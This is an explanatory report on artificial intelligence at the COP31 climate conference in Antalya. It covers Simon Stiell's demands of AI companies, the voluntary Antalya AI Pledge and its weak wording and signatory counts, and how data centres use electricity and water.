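# AI at the COP31 climate summit: Simon Stiell's "double-edged sword" speech and the Antalya AI Pledge

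## COP31, its voluntary pledges and the electricity behind AI

COP31, the United Nations' annual climate conference, took place in Antalya, on Türkiye's Mediterranean coast, from 9 to 22 November 2026. In a speech there on 16 November, Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, called artificial intelligence "a double-edged sword" and told AI companies what they must do to keep the public's trust. The same day, Türkiye and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, launched the Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge, a voluntary text on AI and the climate that governments, companies and others can sign. The background to both is the large amount of electricity used by data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs.

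### Who decides at a COP

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) is a 1992 treaty. Its Parties are the countries that have joined it and the European Union, and they meet each year as the Conference of the Parties (COP). The same delegations also meet as the CMA, the governing body of the 2015 Paris Agreement, under which each country sets its own climate plan. Decision numbers in UN climate documents identify the meeting, so 9/CP.28 is the ninth decision of COP28 and 1/CMA.5 is the first decision of the fifth CMA session.

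Parties have never agreed on a rule for voting, so they decide by consensus. In practice a text passes if nobody objects when the president brings down the gavel, and a few determined objectors can stop it.

"UNFCCC" is also the everyday name of the treaty's secretariat, which Stiell heads as Executive Secretary. He has no vote. Stiell (2026), in *These are crucial days ahead for climate cooperation*, told reporters in Antalya that almost 200 Parties "own this process", under the guidance of each year's presidency. On 3 December, eleven days after the conference closed, Stiell (2026), in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*, described his staff as custodians of the agreements. He said the secretariat will advise presidencies more directly, talk to governments all year round and keep a better public record of what companies, cities and others have promised. Companies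 are not Parties, and nobody in the secretariat can order a company to disclose its electricity use or switch off a gas turbine. A country would need its own law to do that. When Stiell says that AI companies "must" do something, he is using the influence of his office, but his statement has no legal force.

### One conference, two countries in charge

Normally the host country also holds the presidency and runs the negotiations. The right to host rotates among the UN's regional groups, and both Türkiye and Australia, in partnership with the Pacific island states, wanted it for 2026. Daily Sabah's *COP31 in Türkiye seen as opportunity to revive climate action* mentions "strong competition" between the two. Neither gave way until the last days of COP30 in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025. If they had not settled, the conference would have gone by default to Bonn, where the secretariat has its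 offices.

Türkiye hosted COP31 and held its presidency, while Australia led the negotiations. Health Policy Watch's *COP30 ends with plans to make more plans* calls this an "unprecedented power-sharing arrangement". Murat Kurum, the Turkish environment minister, was COP31 President and chaired the closing session. The Australian minister Chris Bowen was President of Negotiations. The AI pledge came from the Turkish side and the ITU, and Bowen's negotiators did not have to get anyone to agree to it.

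### Decisions, pledges and the failed Antalya Pact

A negotiated decision is a text that all Parties have accepted by consensus. Few such decisions bind countries as a treaty does, but they set the rules under the Paris Agreement and give UN bodies instructions. The COP31 agenda had 165 items that earlier decisions required Parties to negotiate.

The Action Agenda runs alongside the negotiations and consists of voluntary initiatives put together by a presidency, a UN agency or a group of countries. These commit only those who join, usually without legal force. For example, around 80 countries signed up in Antalya to a global target of meeting 35% of final energy use with electricity by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). The Antalya AI Pledge is another such initiative. In COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, the signatories, who may be Parties or anyone else, affirm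 that its objectives are voluntary and "create no new obligations". Such a text can be agreed quickly because governments that dislike it can stay out, but they also face no penalty for doing so.

Some Parties strongly defend the separation between the two tracks, and it was central to the main dispute at COP31. COP presidencies often propose a "cover decision", an overarching text for political issues that the other decisions do not properly address, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *COP30 decisions* explains. Kurum and Bowen had announced at a preparatory meeting in Fiji that they would pursue one. Australia circulated the first draft of what became the "Antalya Pact" on 16 November. Countries disagreed about its contents and about whether it should exist, according to Global Issues' *COP31 enters decisive week as climate talks face political test* (2026).

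The conference was due to end on Friday 20 November but ran until Sunday 22 November, making it the longest COP in history. A third draft of the pact came out that Sunday, and Kurum told delegates that nobody had got everything they wanted. After objections from the floor, he said, "I understand that there is no agreement on this text" (Xinhua, *COP31 fails to reach consensus on Antalya Pact*, 2026), and the pact was not adopted.

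Accounts differ on whom to blame for the pact's collapse. The EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the text, which Carbon Brief said lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or scaling up climate finance. The EU's side called it too weak to be worth adopting. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, mainly blame the EU, which they say threatened to walk out unless the pact mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. They write for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that generally sides with developing countries in these talks, and much of their account relies on unnamed sources. They also report that the EU and its allies wanted the pact to include a "roadmap" away from fossil fuels that Brazil had begun as a voluntary initiative, and that some developing countries replied that they could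 not join a consensus on a text containing any voluntary initiative. If that is right, a sponsor trying to turn the AI pledge into a formal decision would have faced the same objection, whatever the pledge said.

The collapse of the pact did not affect the pledge, which never depended on it. Many other decisions also stood. Parties adopted texts on adaptation to climate change, a climate finance work programme, the Adaptation Fund and "just transition", which means help for the workers and communities that lose out when an economy gives up fossil fuels. Carbon Brief rates the results on just transition and on support after climate disasters as fairly limited or procedural. Parties failed to agree on the work programme for cutting emissions. They also failed to agree on an item about how the UNFCCC takes its decisions, which now rolls over to the next session. Some had called for dropping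 the consensus requirement for political deals, but Stiell's reforms stop short of that, as The Straits Times' *UN climate body sets out reforms after collapse of COP31 talks* (2026) notes.

The decisions adopted at COP31 probably mention AI barely or not at all. Parties adopted seven decisions on technology, where a mention would be most likely. The most significant, in Chatterjee and Kung's view, concerned who will host the UN's Climate Technology Centre. Negotiators meeting in Bonn in June had sent two draft decisions on technology to Antalya, and neither draft, as printed in UNFCCC's *Report of the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice* (2026), contains the words "artificial intelligence". The drafts do cite, by number only, two decisions from 2023 that had given AI a place in the UN's technology work. The first 25 paragraphs of the pact, in the version that the UNFCCC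 (2026) dated 2 a.m. on the last day, do not mention AI either. Drafts can change in the final hours, so this is not proof, but it is consistent with how AI otherwise featured at COP31, which was almost entirely in speeches and pledges.

### How AI entered the climate talks

AI's formal history in the UNFCCC starts with those two decisions of 2023. In 2010 Parties had set up a Technology Mechanism to help developing countries get climate technology. It has a policy arm, the Technology Executive Committee, and a practical arm, the Climate Technology Centre and Network, which answers countries' requests for technical help. This help is modest in scale, with a ceiling for a single request that recently rose from $250,000 to $300,000.

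In June 2023 the Mechanism launched an initiative called AI for Climate Action, and at COP28 in Dubai that winter Parties asked both arms to carry it out. Ferraz da Silva, who chairs the policy committee, gives it two objectives in *UNFCCC Technology Mechanism Initiative on AI for Climate Action* (2026). The first is to explore what AI can do for climate action in developing countries, especially the poorest countries and small island states. The second is to address AI's risks, including energy consumption, data security and the digital divide, so AI's electricity use was part of the UN's brief from early on. The work has focused more on the first objective. It includes a technical paper, yearly contests for useful applications, a forum with 300 participants and, since April 2026, a hub of open-source tools that developing countries can use for free. The workplan for 2024 to 2027, which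 Kim and Rudloff presented to the two bodies in *Update on the implementation of the workplan of the Technology Mechanism Initiative* (2025), has workstreams for supporting countries' technology priorities, for training and for raising awareness, but none for the companies that build data centres.

Voluntary pledges extended to AI and other digital technology a year later. The Azerbaijani presidency launched the Declaration on Green Digital Action at COP29 in Baku on 16 November 2024, exactly two years before the Antalya pledge.

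At COP30 in Belém, "science, technology and artificial intelligence" was a listed theme on the opening day. David Tindall, a sociologist who attended, considers COP30 the first COP to make AI a central agenda theme. His article *AI in climate action* (Reccessary, 2025) describes two of the new ventures there: the Green Digital Action Hub, a global platform for a greener and more inclusive digital economy, and an AI Climate Institute meant to help countries of the Global South build their own AI tools. Both were outside the negotiations, where Parties adopted the Belém Technology Implementation Programme for climate technology in general. In that UNFCCC decision, they asked the Technology Mechanism's two bodies to include the programme in their plans and report on it every year.

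The texts Parties have negotiated treat AI mainly as a tool that poorer countries should be able to use, while requests that companies change how they power their data centres have come in speeches and voluntary texts. The preamble of the Antalya AI Pledge cites the whole line of texts from the COP28 decisions to Belém, which makes the pledge look like the next step in a single series.

### What a data centre does with electricity and water

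A data centre's chips compute by switching tiny currents on and off, and practically all the electricity the centre uses becomes heat. A single chip of the kind that trains and runs AI models draws about a kilowatt, as much as a small room heater. One cabinet of these chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts, and a big site has thousands of cabinets. Some of the computing is for training, in which many thousands of chips run for weeks or months to produce a model. The rest is for using the finished model, and each question someone asks it takes a little more computing.

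Chips fail if their heat isn't removed, and the fans, pumps and chillers that remove it also use electricity. Engineers track this overhead by dividing a site's total electricity use by the amount that reaches the computers. A result of 1.2 means that for every 10 units the computers use, cooling and other equipment use another 2.

Data centres use water because evaporation is a cheap way to remove heat. Evaporating a litre of water absorbs roughly two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour, so a site that sheds all its heat this way loses about 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts around the clock would lose about 3.6 million litres a day. Operators can avoid most of this with sealed loops and air-cooled radiators, but in hot weather those usually need more electricity, so a company that advertises savings in water or electricity may be using more of the other. Data centres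 also use water indirectly through their electricity supply, because coal, gas and nuclear plants mostly use water for cooling. The same water use matters more in a drought than in a wet region.

### Gigawatts, terawatt-hours and carbon

Arguments about AI often involve both power and energy, and people mix them up. Power is a rate, like speed, and is measured in watts. A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. Energy is an amount, like distance, and is usually measured in watt-hours. A watt-hour is one watt sustained for an hour, and a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.

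Companies tend to announce new data centres in gigawatts, a unit of power, while energy agencies report yearly consumption in terawatt-hours, a unit of energy. Energy is power multiplied by time. A year has 8,760 hours, so a data centre that draws one gigawatt without a break uses 8.76 terawatt-hours in a year. Yearly use calculated this way is a maximum, because the announced figure is normally the most that a site can draw. At an average load of 70%, the same site would use about 6.1 terawatt-hours.

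Power plants have the same gap, and it is often much wider. A one-gigawatt solar farm produces nothing at night and little under cloud, so over a year it may generate only a fifth of the electricity a one-gigawatt data centre could consume.

Grid operators worry about power because they need enough plants and lines for the single busiest hour. Carbon emissions depend on energy. They equal the electricity used multiplied by the carbon released per kilowatt-hour, which depends on the source. The 100-megawatt data centre, running all year, would use 876 million kilowatt-hours. Coal plants release around a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, so on coal alone the site would cause nearly 900,000 tonnes of emissions a year. On efficient gas plants, at about 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, the same computing would cause 350,000 tonnes. On wind, solar or nuclear power, it would cause close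 to zero, apart from the emissions from building and supplying the plants.

Most data centres draw on a shared grid, so their electricity can't be traced to particular power plants. One way to estimate the emissions from that electricity is to use the grid's average. Another is to count the emissions from the extra generation the data centre causes. If wind farms are already producing all they can, the extra electricity comes from a plant with spare capacity, which in many countries is a gas plant. These two methods can therefore give quite different figures for the same data centre, and a third, which counts wind power the owner has bought under contract elsewhere, may give a figure of zero.

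## What Simon Stiell asked of AI companies

Stiell spoke at the Green Digital Action Roundtable on AI, where Türkiye and the ITU launched their pledge. The Indian news agency IANS gives the fullest account of the speech in *UN climate chief urges shift to renewable energy* (2026). *UN climate chief warns of AI 'double-edged sword' at COP31* (2026), an AFP report on the site of the South African broadcaster eNCA, adds some quotations.

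Stiell said AI could give families earlier warning of floods, help farmers prepare for droughts and make electricity grids more efficient as they take on more wind and solar power. But he objected to the way the industry is growing. He said data centres' demand for electricity is straining power systems, raising costs for households and businesses and threatening the world's climate goals.

### Costs today, savings later

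Stiell's main argument is that many of AI's climate benefits are still to come and may not go to the people it harms now. A data centre that runs on coal or gas pollutes from the day it opens, and people nearby may soon see higher electricity bills. He said nobody can ask the public to accept higher bills, more pollution and deeper inequality now "in exchange for promises of a better tomorrow".

Stiell rejected the argument that AI's emissions are excusable because it may end up preventing more than it causes. "Claims about future emissions savings cannot excuse rising pollution now," he said. This can be true even if the savings are real. Suppose a gas-powered data centre causes a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and the AI models running there help other industries avoid three million, for a net reduction of two million tonnes. Those savings are a good reason to run the models,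 but they don't justify using gas, because the models would work just as well on wind power and the net reduction would then be three million tonnes.

The argument is weaker where clean power is not available in time. If a company would have to wait three years for a wind farm and a grid connection, its choice may be between AI on gas now and no AI until then. In that case the three million tonnes do count in favour of gas, provided the figure is reliable. An inspector can measure the million tonnes at the chimney, but the three million depends on an estimate of what would have happened without AI. Carbon dioxide also stays in the atmosphere for centuries, as Al-Monitor (2026) notes, so if the savings never arrive, the damage from the gas remains. Stiell's position is therefore a reasonable rule when the savings are uncertain, but it does not prove that a gas-powered data centre always makes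 the climate worse.

### Six demands

Stiell asked chief executives and boards to set credible climate targets and to bring their business and investment plans into line with the goals that countries have agreed, including those of the Paris Agreement. What counts as credible is open to dispute, because the goals apply to countries and no agreed rule divides them among companies. One possible yardstick is the average cut needed worldwide. In *Secretary-General's special address at London Climate Action Week*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres (2026) said that global emissions must fall by 60% by 2035 to keep the Paris goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C within reach. If an AI company aimed only to match that average while its electricity use tripled, it would have to cut the carbon released per kilowatt-hour by 87%. In an industry growing this fast, a company's target for emissions per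 task can look impressive while its total emissions rise.

Stiell asked for data centres to run on renewable power, with new clean generation coming online as demand grows and without the cost falling on households or other parts of the economy. If a company signs a contract with an existing wind farm, it can report clean power, but the farm generates no more than before, and its previous customers have to get electricity elsewhere, possibly from a gas plant. Emissions fall only if the company pays for generation that would not otherwise have been built. Stiell also criticised developers who build gas plants at their own sites to get around the limits of the grid, saying that taking fossil fuels off the grid "does not take their emissions out of the ...".

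Stiell's efficiency demand is probably the hardest for the companies to meet. He wanted efficiency gains to lower total emissions, not just to let the industry use more energy. If a company halves the electricity it needs per task but handles three times as many tasks, its electricity use still rises by half. Economists call this a rebound effect when the savings themselves encourage the extra use.

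If every additional kilowatt-hour came from new wind and solar farms, data centres' emissions would stop rising but would not fall, because some of the electricity they already use comes from fossil fuels. eNCA cites International Energy Agency (IEA) figures that put coal at about 30% of data centres' electricity and natural gas at 26%. Companies could still grow, but to bring total emissions down they would also have to replace some of this fossil power or use less of it.

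Stiell also asked companies to disclose how much energy and water they use. Most of his other demands depend on this, since outsiders cannot tell whether a company's emissions are falling without knowing how much electricity it buys and where. A worldwide total would satisfy the demand as IANS reports it, but residents worried about their reservoir need to know how much water one site uses, preferably in the driest month. Companies now have less reason to say that no common method exists, because ITU (2026) has published what it calls the world's first international guidelines for measuring AI's full environmental footprint.

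In IANS's paraphrase, Stiell said affected communities should have "a meaningful voice" in decisions. This could mean anything from a public meeting to a right of refusal. People have little chance of changing anything at a meeting held after the developer has bought the land and ordered the turbines, so the timing of a consultation probably matters as much as its form.

Stiell's last demand was that developing countries share in the benefits of AI. He said these countries mainly lack finance, computing capacity and reliable data, and asked for affordable, efficient tools designed around their needs. His example was CLIMAID, a Tanzanian project for assessing climate risks that won this year's UN award for AI in climate action. He said the energy transition "already risks moving at two speeds" and that AI should help to close the gap. He also acknowledged, in Eco-Business' *Developing countries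 'missing out' on COP31's climate delivery push*, that many developing countries had struggled to take part in the Action Agenda, which includes the AI pledge.

### "On thin ice"

Stiell told the companies that doing all this was in their own interest. "AI companies' licence to operate is already on thin ice," he said. In business, the phrase usually means public acceptance, which a company can lose even while its legal permits remain valid. He said communities were already resisting data centres over water supplies, electricity bills and environmental damage. He also warned that political shifts could bring tougher regulation, and that unchecked warming would hurt the economies technology companies depend on.

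The warning about local resistance is the most convincing of these. A developer whose plans anger a town may lose months or the whole site, and it bears that loss itself. It can look for another town, but it has to start again, and residents there may have heard about the earlier dispute.

The threat of regulation is harder to assess. Stiell cannot impose regulation himself, and a new law would normally apply to careful and careless companies alike. Each company therefore has more reason to want the others to behave well than to spend its own money on doing the same.

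Warming is the weakest of the three as an appeal to self-interest. A company that burns gas to open a data centre a year early gets all the extra profit but bears only a tiny share of the damage from its emissions, which is spread over the whole world and many decades. So every technology company could agree with Stiell that a hotter world is bad for business and still build the gas plant.

Stiell said people could also turn against the industry if AI spreads false information, weakens science, divides societies and leaves wealth in fewer hands. IANS reports no specific demand on these points. Cheaper tools for developing countries would slightly reduce the concentration of wealth, but none of the six demands would stop a chatbot from giving false answers about the climate. Others at COP31 were working on that problem. Three days earlier, the Global Initiative for Information Integrity on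 Climate Change, which the UN helped to set up, had issued guidance on how people can get credible climate information from AI, Global Issues reported.

### What Stiell had said before

In Antalya, Stiell said the task was to blunt the "dangerous edges" of AI and similar technologies and sharpen their "catalytic ones". He had used nearly the same image in September 2025, when he opened New York Climate Week. That speech was about speeding up climate action in general and discussed AI only briefly. He was cautious about AI and advised the people who run AI platforms to use renewable power and become more efficient.

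Stiell did not mention AI in two of his main statements over the following months. Both are in *Executive Secretary Communications*, a UNFCCC collection of his speeches and statements. In his first major speech after COP30, given in Istanbul in February 2026, he set out a plan for what he called the "era of implementation", covering clean energy projects, finance, coalitions of ambitious countries and reform of the UN process. His written statement on the close of the June 2026 talks in Bonn dealt with slow negotiations and the Turkish presidency's targets for electrification, cities and waste.

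By November, Stiell had expanded a short piece of advice into a list of conditions. He still asked for renewable power and efficiency, but he now wanted the power to come from new plants and the efficiency to lower total emissions. He had also added conditions on household bills, community consent and the concentration of wealth.

Stiell had made some of these points in other speeches, and in Antalya he applied them to AI companies. In Istanbul he had promised that climate action would lower household bills, and had blamed coal, oil and gas for spiralling costs. In Antalya he counted data centres among the causes of higher bills. At the close of COP30 he had said that disinformation was trying to keep the old polluting economy alive, without connecting it to AI. A year later he warned AI companies that disinformation could lose them the public's trust. He had also told governments in Istanbul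 that climate cooperation was "indisputably in every nation's self-interest", and in Antalya he made much the same argument to company boards.

### Guterres's call in London

Guterres had made his own demands of the industry five months before Stiell's speech. At London Climate Action Week on 23 June 2026, during an energy crisis that followed conflict in the Middle East, he listed seven steps for moving away from fossil fuels. The third concerned AI data centres. He said they already use more electricity than most countries and could use more than all but five by 2030. He also said they take up land, "often in places that see few of the benefits", and that communities frequently know little about the environmental effects of what companies are building around them.

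Guterres proposed an AI Environmental Transparency Initiative, under which every major AI company would measure and publish the full environmental impact of its systems, including their carbon, water and land footprints. Each would also commit to powering every data centre with renewable energy by 2030. "It is time to come clean," he said. He did not say who would run the initiative, who would check the figures or what would happen to a company that refused to take part.

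Guterres and Stiell agree on the direction, but Guterres asked for fewer things and was more exact about them. He gave a deadline, while IANS reports none from Stiell, and he asked for carbon and land figures as well as water. Stiell's requests also covered new generation, total emissions and a say for communities, none of which appears in Guterres's passage on AI. On bills, Guterres said only that companies should stop shifting burdens onto those least able to bear them. Both said AI could help with climate change, but Stiell said more about how poorer countries might get to use it.

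Their demands on electricity would also work differently in practice. Guterres's wording leaves open whether a contract with an existing wind farm is enough. If it is, companies could meet the 2030 deadline largely by signing such contracts, with little effect on emissions. Stiell's demand for new generation rules this out, but it sets no date, so a company can always promise to build later. Requiring new renewable power for every data centre by 2030 would combine the two demands and be much harder to satisfy through paperwork alone.

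It would also be very hard to meet in practice. According to IEA figures cited by eNCA, renewables provide about 27% of data centres' electricity, so Guterres was asking companies to replace the other 73% within about four years, while demand keeps growing. Taken literally, "renewable" would even rule out nuclear power, which provides about 15% of the total and causes very little carbon pollution. The Antalya pledge avoids this difficulty by accepting what ITU's summary calls "low- and zero-emission" sources.

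### Moral claims, self-interest and law

Stiell addressed companies, but they can meet his demands only in part without help from governments. His demands also appeal to different motives.

| Demand | Main appeal | What a company can do alone | What takes a government |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credible climate targets | Moral, with some benefit to reputation | Publish a target for total emissions | Penalties for missing it |
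| New renewable power at no cost to households | Moral | Pay for new plants | Rules on who pays for power lines and backup plants |
| Efficiency that lowers total emissions | Self-interest for the efficiency, moral for the lower total | Use less electricity per task | A cap or a price on emissions |
| Disclosure of energy and water use | Moral | Publish figures for each site | The same figures from every competitor |
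| A voice for communities | Both | Consult people before choosing a site | A legal right to be heard or to refuse |
| Benefits for developing countries | Mainly moral | Offer cheap tools and computing time | Public finance for grids, data and training |

The moral demands rest on an idea of fairness that not everyone shares. Someone who cares only about AI's net benefit could accept higher bills in one town if AI did enough good elsewhere. Stiell said that AI's benefits must outweigh its costs and that all countries must share in them. An AI boom could meet the first condition without meeting the second, so a company that disputes only his figures on pollution or bills has not fully answered him.

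Companies have commercial reasons to do some of what Stiell asked. Using less electricity per task saves money, and consulting a town early can be cheaper than a long fight with it. But a company that wants to sell more computing has no commercial reason to ensure that its total emissions fall. Companies also have a reason to avoid disclosure, because the first to publish detailed water figures for each site gives journalists and campaigners something to criticise, while its secretive rivals escape attention. A law requiring every company to publish these figures would remove that disadvantage.

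Household bills are the clearest case for government action. A company can pay for its own wind farm, but households help pay for the wider grid through electricity prices and charges, which in many places a regulator approves. A company that wants to protect its neighbours from higher bills may therefore need the regulator's agreement.

The UN has little influence over the United States, where many of the largest AI companies are based. The US moved to leave the UNFCCC in January 2026, a decision Stiell called "a colossal own goal" in a UNFCCC statement. In Antalya he also looked to other forums, describing the work of Türkiye and the ITU as an initial step and saying that AI would be a central issue when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The G20 is a group of major economies whose members, unlike the UNFCCC secretariat, can pass laws.

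Neither man called for laws on AI's footprint in these speeches. In IANS's account, Stiell mentioned regulation only as something that might happen to the companies. Guterres asked AI companies for a voluntary commitment, but he was tougher on the oil and gas industry in the same speech. He said the UN's methane alert system had sent out more than 5,000 alerts about leaks in 33 countries, and only 12% had received a response. He concluded that for methane "voluntary action is no longer enough", and called on governments to set a new global standard for oil and gas producers.

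## What the Antalya AI Pledge says and why its sponsors defend it

The Turkish presidency released the Antalya AI Pledge on 27 October 2026 and invited countries and organisations to sign it, according to World Resources Institute's *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026). The text had been public for almost three weeks when Stiell spoke at its launch, and he demanded much more than it contained.

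Countries, companies, investors, research institutions, international organisations, cities and campaign groups can sign the pledge. Under COP31's text, every signatory endorses the same main part, which is roughly a thousand words long, and can choose extra commitments from an annex. In the main part, signatories declare a shared ambition to make AI "part of the climate solution" and commit to international cooperation and to action in four areas.

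### The four areas of action

The pledge is most concrete on infrastructure. Signatories commit to power and build data centres and their hardware sustainably. The text suggests raising the share of data centres that run on zero- and low-emission energy, designing sites to use less energy and water, connecting them to the grid so that it can meet the extra demand sustainably, and "appropriately allocating" the cost of new infrastructure such as transmission lines. That last suggestion is the closest the pledge comes to household bills, but it does not define an appropriate split. A regulator could call it appropriate to charge a data centre for the whole of a new power line or to spread the cost over every customer in the region.

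Signatories also commit to "design, manage or procure" AI responsibly, for instance by following international sustainability standards and reusing and recycling old equipment. The word "procure" makes the pledge relevant to organisations that only buy AI, such as a university that owns no data centre but can prefer suppliers that follow the standards. ITU's *Green Digital Action* notes that EAUC, a sustainability network for universities and colleges, has called on its whole sector to sign.

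The pledge's commitment on measurement is to "support" the assessment and reporting of AI's environmental impacts. A company could do that without reporting anything about itself. For example, it could pay for a course that teaches officials how to estimate a data centre's emissions while keeping its own electricity use secret. The pledge also suggests making it easier to share results and data where national law allows. For methods, it refers to existing standards, including the guidelines the ITU issued this year.

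The remaining area is help for developing countries. Signatories commit to strengthening financial support and technical infrastructure for AI that serves climate action. This could include fairer access to computing capacity, data and training, as well as concessional finance (grants or loans on easier terms than the market offers). The text lists possible uses ranging from early warning of disasters to managing electricity grids and monitoring emissions. It does not specify an amount of money or divide the task among the signatories.

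### How the wording limits the commitments

In all four areas, the words "for example by" come before the specific steps, so the commitment is to the general aim and the steps are only illustrations. A company that recycles its old chips but buys no clean power can say it is building its infrastructure sustainably, because clean power is only one of the examples.

The phrase "national circumstances" appears five times in the main text and again in the introduction to the annex for countries. It lets each government judge how much it can reasonably do. This is sensible for a small island state that gets most of its electricity from diesel generators and could not run a data centre on clean power next year. But it also covers a rich country with plenty of wind, and the pledge has no test to distinguish the two. The phrase suits a multinational company even less, because the company could cite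 the circumstances of whichever country it builds in.

The first five options for countries all use the word "progressively", which sets no deadline, and the text doesn't say how fast progress should be. Together with the emphasis on shares, this allows a signatory to follow the pledge while its emissions rise. Suppose a company's data centres use 100 units of electricity, half of it from fossil fuels. Five years later they use 200 units, and the clean share has risen to 60%. The company has done what the pledge suggests, but its fossil electricity has gone up from 50 units to 80.

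The broadest limit is the clause that rules out new obligations. Under it, signatories carry out the "non-prescriptive" objectives in line with national legislation, "including on data sharing and disclosure". If a country's law lets data centres keep their electricity use confidential, signing the pledge does not oblige the government to change that law.

Some descriptions of the pledge are firmer than the pledge itself. In its launch announcement, ITU wrote that signatories commit to "measurable actions". Governments and companies could measure many of these actions, but the main text sets no figure that anyone has to reach. In summarising the infrastructure area, ITU also replaced the pledge's "for example by" with "including by", which would make cleaner power part of the promise. Eco-Business' *Türkiye seeks global backing for 'climate responsible AI' at COP31* described the pledge as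 asking governments and companies to disclose data centres' energy use and shift to renewables. In the final text, countries can choose whether to request disclosure from AI providers, and the pledge refers to "zero- and low-emission" power, which is a wider category than renewables.

### Optional commitments

Signatories use the annexes to say what they intend to do in practice. Annex A is for Parties. It is a list with a box beside each item, and a government ticks those that match its "interest and priorities". It does so with a view to working them gradually into its policies, laws and public purchasing. The list begins with these options:

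- **A1:** ask providers of AI systems and services to disclose data on their energy use and environmental impact, using recognised international standards.
- **A2:** start compiling and publishing a national inventory of the energy use and greenhouse gas emissions of digital technology, with the goal of covering AI later.
- **B1:** require AI infrastructure to run on zero- and low-emission energy.
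- **B2:** adopt guidelines or purchasing rules for data centres and AI hardware, covering efficiency, cooling, repair, recycling and electronic waste.
- **C1:** train people to design sustainable AI solutions and use them effectively.

The range also extends to computing capacity, according to ITU.

B1 is potentially the strongest line in the pledge because it uses the word "require", and only a government can impose such a requirement. A country could, for instance, refuse a permit to any new data centre that does not get 70% of its electricity from clean sources, and raise the threshold every two years. Every company that wanted to build there would have to comply, whether or not it had signed the pledge. But ticking B1 only records an interest in making such a rule, and the word "progressively" leaves the timing to the government.

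A1 is softer because its verb is "request", so a provider can decline. Governments still have some bargaining power because they buy a lot of software. If ten governments put the same questions about electricity and water into their tenders, a supplier might find it easier to publish the answers than to lose the contracts. A2 would be useful because a government that wants to limit AI's emissions first needs to know roughly how large they are, and national energy statistics don't usually separate AI from other uses of electricity.

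Companies and other organisations probably choose from lists of their own. The main text refers to each signatory's "respective annex", and the number of commitments on launch day also suggests separate lists. Türkiye's industry and technology minister, Mehmet Fatih Kacır, said signatories had made 271 concrete commitments by that morning, according to the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı. Ten countries would have had to make about 27 each to reach that total alone, while the average across all 80 endorsements is a little over three. Kacır's figure counts a promise to train staff the same as a promise to change a country's power supply.

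### Yearly stocktakes until 2030

The pledge invites signatories to take stock of their "collective progress" at every COP from COP32, at the end of 2027, until 2030. That would make four stocktakes if the conferences remain annual. International AI summits and the ITU's AI for Good meetings are to support the work between COPs.

Green Digital Action, a partnership of public bodies and companies that the ITU started in 2023, will host the process with the UNFCCC's Technology Mechanism. The ITU is therefore both a sponsor of the pledge and the organiser of its review. The task described in the text is to "review and showcase" progress, but a review should also identify those who have done nothing, whom a showcase would leave out.

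The word "collective" means the group could report progress even if 20 signatories cut their emissions sharply and 60 made no effort, and the main text does not require it to publish results for each member. ITU expects the yearly tracking to ensure "accountability and momentum". The tracking could provide some of both if signatories agree on a common starting point and report against it, but the main text leaves them to work out the methods as they go.

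### Who signed and who stayed away

eNCA reported that the pledge had 80 endorsements at its launch, ten of them from countries. The endorsers did not include the United States, China, the European Union, the chip designer Nvidia, or the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic.

The counts differ slightly. bdnews24.com's *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026), published on 18 November, gives 90 endorsements and nine countries. The larger total may include organisations that signed during the day, since Kacır's figure of 80 dated from Monday morning. bdnews24.com says all the countries except South Korea were small. Türkiye has more than 80 million people, so the nine may leave out the host, and adding it would give the ten in the other count.

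Apart from the sponsor, South Korea is the only one of these governments that the launch coverage names, and it joined late. Kim Eun-jae (2026) reported in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo (*한국도 ‘AI 서약’ 동참키로… 국제사회에 의사 전달*) that the climate and science ministries were still negotiating with each other in the last days before the launch. They settled the matter on 12 November and informed Türkiye and the ITU the next day. If a government that was willing to join needed that long, others may have run out of time.

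The turnout was still poor compared with similar pledges. The Declaration on Green Digital Action, launched at COP29 in 2024, had the support of 75 countries and more than 1,170 other organisations by the end of that conference, according to ITU. Comparing that with the AI pledge's launch-day figure is a little unfair, because some of the declaration's support came in the eight days after its launch. But around 80 countries joined the electrification target in Antalya, which was also voluntary, so governments there were evidently willing to sign such pledges even though most did not sign this one.

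The pledge creates no obligations, so the burden is unlikely to have deterred governments that stayed out. A government might stay out because it considers the text too weak to endorse, or because it suspects that a voluntary text on AI will later become binding. The US absence is easier to explain, because the country has withdrawn from the UN climate process. bdnews24.com notes that Donald Trump also favours unrestricted growth in AI and continued use of fossil fuels.

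Among the big technology companies, only China's Alibaba had signed by 18 November. The World Business Council for Sustainable Development, a business group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, also signed. Its signature is much weaker support than those companies' own signatures would be. The pledge's commitments apply only to signatories, so Amazon can ignore them and remain a member of the council, which itself runs no large data centres.

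Meta, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia did not answer bdnews24.com's requests for comment. Amazon would not discuss the pledge but pointed to its own new target of cutting the carbon intensity of its electricity, or emissions per kilowatt-hour, by 65% between 2019 and 2030. That is a large cut, and the target is more exact than anything in the pledge's main text. But if Amazon's electricity use tripled over those years, its emissions from electricity would end up about 5% higher than in 2019. Amazon also repeated its commitment to reach net-zero emissions by 2040, which would cover its total emissions.

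The ITU says it is talking to the major technology companies and will keep the pledge open for signature until COP32. Around the start of December, it was still using its website to invite governments and organisations to endorse the pledge.

### The case for a voluntary start

The sponsors acknowledge that 80 endorsements are not enough. "Eighty is not a limit," said Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy secretary-general, who told AFP that the point of the launch was "creating momentum". In this view, the number of first-day signatures matters less than having a text that others can join.

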